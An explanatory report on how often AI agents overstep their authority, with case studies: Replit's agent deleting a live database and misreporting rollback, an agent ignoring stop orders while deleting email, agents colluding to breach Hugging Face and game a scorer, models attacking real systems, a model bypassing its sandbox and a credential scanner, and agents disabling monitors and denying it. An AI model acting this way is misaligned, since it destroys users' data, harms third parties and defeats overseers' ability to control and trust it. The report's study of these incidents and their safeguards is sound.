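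Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users whom Claude rated as experts in the task got about 12 actions per message, and novices about five.

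An agent thus chooses most of its commands itself, and the user has authorised them only implicitly. The work has also moved towards systems where mistakes can spread further. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and otherwise operating software rose from 14% to 21%.

The June study leaves out non-interactive runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The February figures on interruptions also come only from interactive sessions. The evidence on oversight is therefore weakest for agents that run with nobody watching.

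### Rates from recorded sessions

These figures do not show how often agents overstep. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research organisation Transluce searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for two kinds of misconduct. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main branch. *Overselling* means giving the user a false or overconfident account of the work.

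Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a detailed rubric. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every rating of severe and could overturn it.

| Severe cases | Sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
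| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one severe case of overselling, a broken planning tool that was supposed to interview the user returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each question, recorded them all as the user's decisions and saved the file for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from. This agent would be logged as having asked 16 questions, which is a good reason not to measure consultation by the number of questions.

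These are true rates, because Transluce knows how many sessions it examined. But severe monitor evasion occurred in about 95 of the public sessions and in at most one of Transluce's own, so no single rate can describe coding agents in general. Transluce's staff may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised more closely. The data also can't be used to rank models, since each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

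The rates are probably too low for the behaviour they cover, because the second model could remove false alarms but not add cases that the first had missed. They also cover only some kinds of overstep. Emily's agent, for example, deleted her emails without evading a monitor. It is therefore unsurprising that the rates are far below the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench, which also counted minor oversteps and put agents under pressure to commit them.

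### What users complain about

Complaints cover a wider range of failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or running models at home. The researchers wanted accounts of how an agent had behaved, so they excluded outages, general complaints and tasks too hard for the agent. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts and sorted them into 23 categories. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the model's labels were nearly always right, but it had missed about a third of the failures.

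Six of the categories concern the limits of an agent's authority:

| Reported failure | Number | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acted outside its role | 52 | 0.8% |
| Gave subagents too much work or access | 42 | 0.6% |

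The 7.5% is the share of complaints that involved agents exceeding their scope, not the share of tasks. It also leaves out some breaches of authority, because another 13.0% of the failures were violations of explicit instructions, and some of those instructions presumably set limits.

Complaints about an agent that acted without asking were 3.4 times as common as complaints about one that asked needlessly. This ratio doesn't show how often agents make each mistake, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a needless question that takes a few seconds to answer.

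Mittal and colleagues tested how well complaints reflect experience by surveying 73 regular users of agents. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the failures and said whether they had experienced them. The ranking of failures by experience had almost no correlation with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked earlier to recall a failure.

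People also rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Only 5 of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control while working for them, but it may have happened to others without their knowledge. This survey comes closer to measuring how common failures are than the Reddit posts do. However, it counts people rather than tasks, so someone who has delegated ten tasks has the same weight as someone who has delegated thousands.

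Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% of reported failures to 21%, while complaints about wasted time and resources grew. Because these are shares of a total, the fall could mean that agents got better at following instructions, or only that users reported more problems of other kinds.

### A collection of serious cases

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects more serious cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention. A language model scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent.

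Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the collection includes only cases that somebody caught, so an agent that had erased its traces would probably be missing from it. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

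The collection can't show how often incidents happen either. METR chose 18 of the cases from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating in its own capability evaluations because they seemed the most interesting. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last 2 anonymously. Anthropic's larger number reflects how much it publishes, so ranking developers by number of incidents would penalise those that disclose the most.

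### Counting incidents on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, has tried to track incidents over time. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts that mentioned AI along with misconduct or a shocked reaction and included an image or a link to a chat. They collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model reduced these to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored those from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

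The centre defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers intend. Its count is broader, because an incident could qualify by being either covert or contrary to the user's intentions. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the report not fully credible. The centre acknowledges that poor understanding of instructions could explain several of the most harmful cases. Many of the incidents were probably overeager actions or honest mistakes.

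The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9 times, over the period. This is the most striking figure in the study and the hardest to interpret. The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

reports = N × p × s

Here *N* is the number of agent sessions, *p* is the chance of an incident in a session, and *s* is the share of incidents that somebody posts and the search finds. If *p* and *s* stay the same, reports grow as fast as use.

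Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with a 1.7-fold increase in posts that passed the first filter and a 1.3-fold increase in posts combining AI with a negative reaction. These comparisons help rule out the explanation that people were just complaining more about AI, which would have raised *s*. They don't measure *N*, because someone can complain about a chatbot without having used an agent.

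If the 1.7 is the growth in *s*, use and misconduct together must account for a rise of about 2.9 times (4.9 / 1.7). A tripling of agent use in five months would explain all of it. That is plausible, since Claude Code's user base doubled in about six weeks of the period, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, came out in November. Sessions may also have included more actions, which would raise *p* even if agents were no more likely to overstep at any one decision. The centre accepts that wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting could all have contributed, and says its method can't separate them.

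The count also depends heavily on where people look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news stories, added 148 incidents of every kind between May and July 2026. The centre found more than that on X in June alone. X is also biased, towards programmers and AI enthusiasts who are free to share their screens. Many professional developers can't post transcripts of their employer's code, so the centre expects the true number of incidents to be much higher.

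Later figures don't show a steady rise. In August, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reported that the centre's observatory had recorded more than 300 incidents in July, almost double the number in June. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026, in Chinese) gives the exact figures as 306 and 158. July may have been a record for a calendar month, but the original study had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. That is about 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 in July and 5.3 in June.

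If the centre's method stayed the same and more people were using agents in July than in March, the number of reported incidents per user fell. Agents may have behaved better, or users may have stopped finding such behaviour worth posting about. New products will make later counts harder to interpret. According to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Meta released an agent system called Muse in September, and it quickly gained over four million users. A launch of that size could increase the number of incidents reported on X even if Muse's agents overstep less often than the ones people were already using.

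## Incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions

A well-documented case can show what the user asked for, what the software allowed and which safeguard was missing, but not how often agents misbehave. The best-documented cases are not typical. Like those in METR's collection, they are public because somebody caught them, and most did enough damage or involved a prominent enough person to attract attention.

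### Replit's agent and a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a service that writes software from descriptions in ordinary language. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The project was also under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

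When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible account whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't roll the database back. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but he could have lost it permanently if he had believed the agent.

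The public record doesn't show whether the deletion was an honest mistake or an overeager act. The agent may have taken the empty results to mean that there was nothing left to lose, or it may have understood the freeze and broken it to get the app working.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

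### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running the agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. She asked it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had permission to delete emails and began deleting them in bulk.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03, in capitals, to stop again. The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the agent's processes.

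Yue says her inbox was so large that the harness had to condense the session's history, a step called compaction, and that the condensed version left out her instruction. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But tests on an inbox too small to trigger compaction could not have revealed this fault.

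A lost instruction could explain the first deletions as a mistake, since the model may have had no remaining sign that it was only supposed to make suggestions. It doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and carried on, which would be much worse. A user on X suggested that standing instructions may have told the agent to be proactive. In a reply quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed one.

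Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. A note in one of the agent's commands refers to moving old messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to restore many of them.

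Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule is probably less likely to disappear than a line in a long conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it. As far as Yue's account shows, the agent kept the same access to the inbox.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, began with a test of hacking ability. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

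OpenAI gave each agent a task from ExploitGym. The agent had to capture the flag through one specified vulnerability, and its instructions said that any other approach would fail. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access, although they could use an internal service to install software packages. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

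ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

Agents with no legitimate way forward found that they could leave messages for one another through the package service. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, and by 11 July agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, obtaining limited private data and credentials to several of Hugging Face's internal systems. In the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

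Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, and the company didn't connect it to the intrusion until the next day. OpenAI could have acted much earlier, because in late May one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board and violate a ban on internet access. When agent activity caused an outage in early July, the responders didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings.

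#### What the agents wanted

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly wanted to learn from records on Hugging Face how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to find answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

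Wijk and colleagues base this on messages and transcripts, and had GPT-5.6 Sol tag the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or records of other attempts in 89. With so much overlap, the counts alone can't establish which motive came first, and OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack, and the investigators, who had little time to check its tags, couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Still, the agents discuss the scorer so much in their messages that the general conclusion seems sound.

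Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized". Another did not run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and then treated the message as authorisation. The agents often accepted approval from one another, although an agent can't authorise something its user never agreed to. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

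This incident doesn't clearly fit any of Anthropic's four causes. An overeager agent goes too far in helping its user, but a faked success would have ruined OpenAI's measurement of the models' abilities. The behavior is closer to misalignment, because the agents pursued a score in a way their user would not have wanted. However, the goal came from the task, and there is no sign that the agents sought access to Hugging Face for its own sake.

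Training probably contributed to this behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased during one of these runs. OpenAI believes the messages began when the model generalised from tasks that required it to work with other agents.

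#### What changed and what the case says about products

OpenAI restricted access to the research model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and built more isolated sandboxes. It now monitors written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol trains or is tested with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also added the honeypot test it later used on GPT-6 Astra. It is expanding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, all of which would count as failures if the reward depended only on the outcome.

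The break-in is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Codex would do the same. The main model was never a product, and OpenAI had left out the system prompts, automated review and safety classifiers that its products use. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, using ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Monitoring of the agents' reasoning didn't cover these evaluations. If it had, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

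OpenAI made these findings itself, after it knew what to look for. A lower rate per agent is also less reassuring when agents can share what they find, since one agent was enough to start the main message board. If 20,000 agents run at once and one in 1,000 would break into shared infrastructure, about 20 would do so. At a rate 100 times lower, the expected number would be 0.2, but there would still be an 18% chance of at least one.

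### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and reported on 30 July three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside partner. Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, and the instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. The instructions didn't say which systems were in scope, and Anthropic had switched off Claude's cybersecurity safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

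| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly described them as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
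| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated third-party accounts | Tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, then realised its error and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and collected more credentials | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth |

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that, in the Opus 4.6 case, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It identified the task as impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a fault in the harness. It then looked for another way to reach the target, attacked the outside machine and continued until it used up its token budget.

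#### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that the real systems it attacked were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about possible harm.

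The best evidence comes from experiments that restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with altered information. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. If it had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident without the preceding history were also much more likely to identify them as real. Analysis of the model's internal activity gave weak support to the same conclusion.

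However, Mythos 5 did stop when the evidence was unambiguous, so whether it thought the systems were real affected its behavior to some extent. Biased reasoning may have led it to a conclusion it sincerely believed. The results are evidence against a simple mistake, but they don't show that the model knew the truth and wrote something else.

Opus 4.7 made a different error. It identified the company as real, but assumed the attack was authorised because it could reach the company's systems and the names matched. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This can reasonably be called an honest mistake, although the model almost never questioned its assumption before deleting a real company's records. Mythos 5's conduct is closer to extreme overeagerness, since it stayed focused on the exercise and disregarded the harm.

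Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions in the four incidents. That finding doesn't cover a UK AI Security Institute test that Anthropic has yet to assess. *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) recounts that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside project during that test and invented people to support it. When someone noticed, Mythos 5 tried to make its earlier activity look innocent.

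Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, including a misconfigured exercise that has no solution within its scope. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so their rate on real systems could be lower.

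Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three main incidents, and that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. This supports the decision to hide Claude's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

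### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI also had trouble with agents its staff were using for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, the model was trying to beat a public record for training a small language model in the fewest steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the record's instructions to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox was supposed to prevent this, and earlier models had given up at that point, but this model searched for an hour, found a weakness and published its method.

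OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Nothing was destroyed, but OpenAI couldn't take the information back. The model may have misjudged which instructions had priority, but that can't explain why it worked around the sandbox. It ignored a limit while helping with a task its user had set, which fits overeagerness well.

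In another case, the model tried to recover other participants' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its command for containing a credential, the model disguised the credential and told the user why. A check that evaluates each command separately can miss this behavior because each step may look permissible on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session to alert the user. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. Forgetting instructions may have contributed to the loss of Yue's emails.

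OpenAI then restored limited access. It replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the agent could control on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so a rating based on the outcome may understate how serious the attempt was.

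### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI reported that two agents had interfered with systems meant to detect misconduct. Both were doing routine coding, according to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Its instructions prohibited it from sending messages on the company's chat app, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while reusing code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not.

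OpenAI had also seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not rate the two cases among its most severe.

The agents had apparently read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents followed an instruction too zealously and weakened the monitoring only because it was in the way. It could not rule out a tendency to evade oversight, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also covers the admission.

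The benign reading fits the first case. If the alerts went out through the chat app, an agent told not to send messages there could have switched them off because it followed that instruction too strictly. The benign reading is less convincing in the second case, because eagerness to complete a coding task doesn't explain a false denial. The agent may have lost track of what it had removed and denied it by mistake, or it may have been concealing the change.

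Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving agents the same task with either a monitor or an equally inconvenient component in the way. If agents removed both equally often, over-persistence would be enough to explain the behaviour. If they removed the monitor more often, something about being monitored would be affecting their behaviour.

### What would have prevented each case

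The incidents required different levels of skill from the agent, so the safeguards that would have helped also differ. Whether a confirmation step would have worked is a matter of judgement, because nobody has rerun the incidents with one.

| Case | Needed a highly capable model? | Did the agent already have the access it needed? | Would a confirmation have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's database | No | Yes | Probably |
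| Yue's inbox | No | Yes | Probably |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Yes | Only the internet connection | Probably, if it had asked about scope |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | Yes | Only the internet connection | Yes, if the harness had enforced it |
| The GitHub submission | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Weakened monitoring, October | No | Apparently | Probably, if the prompt had made the effect clear |

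Replit's agent and Yue's needed only broad credentials to delete the data, and a much weaker model with the same access could have done it too. Narrower access would have protected the data from any model. Both users had asked for confirmation, but only in words. If the harness had enforced confirmation, it would have held the command even after the agent ignored or lost the instruction. Lemkin and Yue would also have had good reason to read the confirmation prompt, unlike a tester on someone else's project, though a long series of prompts could have made them less attentive too.

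Confirmation is less useful when an agent can bypass the software that requests it. The long-running model had an instruction that ruled out using GitHub and a sandbox that blocked access to it, but it bypassed both. At Hugging Face, the agents accepted each other's approval. Such cases call for stronger isolation, monitoring that the agent can't alter, and training that makes stopping an acceptable result. Such incidents are likely to become more common as models improve, since earlier models failed at the GitHub submission because they lacked persistence and skill, not because they respected the limit.

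Two of the cases could have ended sooner with a reliable way to stop. Yue told her agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task before it had attacked anyone, but the harness didn't let it.
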